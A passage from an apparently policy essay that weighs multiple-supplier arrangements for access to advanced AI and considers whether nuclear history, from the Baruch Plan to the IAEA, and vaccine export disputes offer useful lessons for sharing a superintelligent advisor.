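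**Several independent suppliers** protect a country even if one of them breaks every promise. France replaced American fuel at Tarapur, and the EU made up for missing AstraZeneca doses with other vaccines. A country refused by the leading AI developer could turn to another if that developer's models were nearly as capable. The suppliers would have to be in different countries, since one government can stop all the companies on its territory, as the American order against Anthropic's models showed in June 2026. But more developers would then have dangerous capabilities and a reason to race, so a country may have to give up some safety or some security of supply.

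### Is nuclear technology the wrong comparison?

Many researchers object to drawing lessons for AI from nuclear history. Hatz, who reviewed 43 works that draw such lessons, lists the objectors' reasons. Nuclear weapons are a narrow military technology, while AI has uses throughout the economy. Software is harder to detect than uranium, private companies lead AI development, experts disagree about AI's risks, and the technology changes fast and unpredictably.

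Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful even if the cases aren't very similar. Nuclear history provides concepts such as deterrence, as well as warnings about what fails, and it makes ambitious plans easier to discuss. It is also useful to know when a nuclear policy would clearly not work for AI.

Software is hard to detect, and this matters most for treaties that limit AI, because inspectors would have to prove that no hidden system exists. A promise to share is easier to check, since recipients know whether they have access, though not always whether they are getting the best answers. Private companies lead AI development, which is a good reason to give the vaccine cases more weight than the nuclear ones. The Serum Institute and AstraZeneca were companies with foreign customers, and governments stopped some of their shipments.

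AI's wide range of uses is a more serious difference. The IAEA's Board could cancel Iran's reactor project and still support its hospitals. One AI advisor could answer questions about both reactors and hospitals, so its holder would have to judge each question, and a nervous holder would refuse many harmless ones. AI developers also replace their models within months, whereas the IAEA's uranium bank took nine years to fill, so a sharing system that governments began to negotiate after a breakthrough would probably arrive too late.

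The size of the holder's lead matters most, because the historical evidence about it is so thin. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put dangerous nuclear work everywhere under an international authority. According to research that Hatz summarises, the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once each superpower could destroy the other. If that is right, terms for sharing a superintelligent advisor are best settled before anyone has one.
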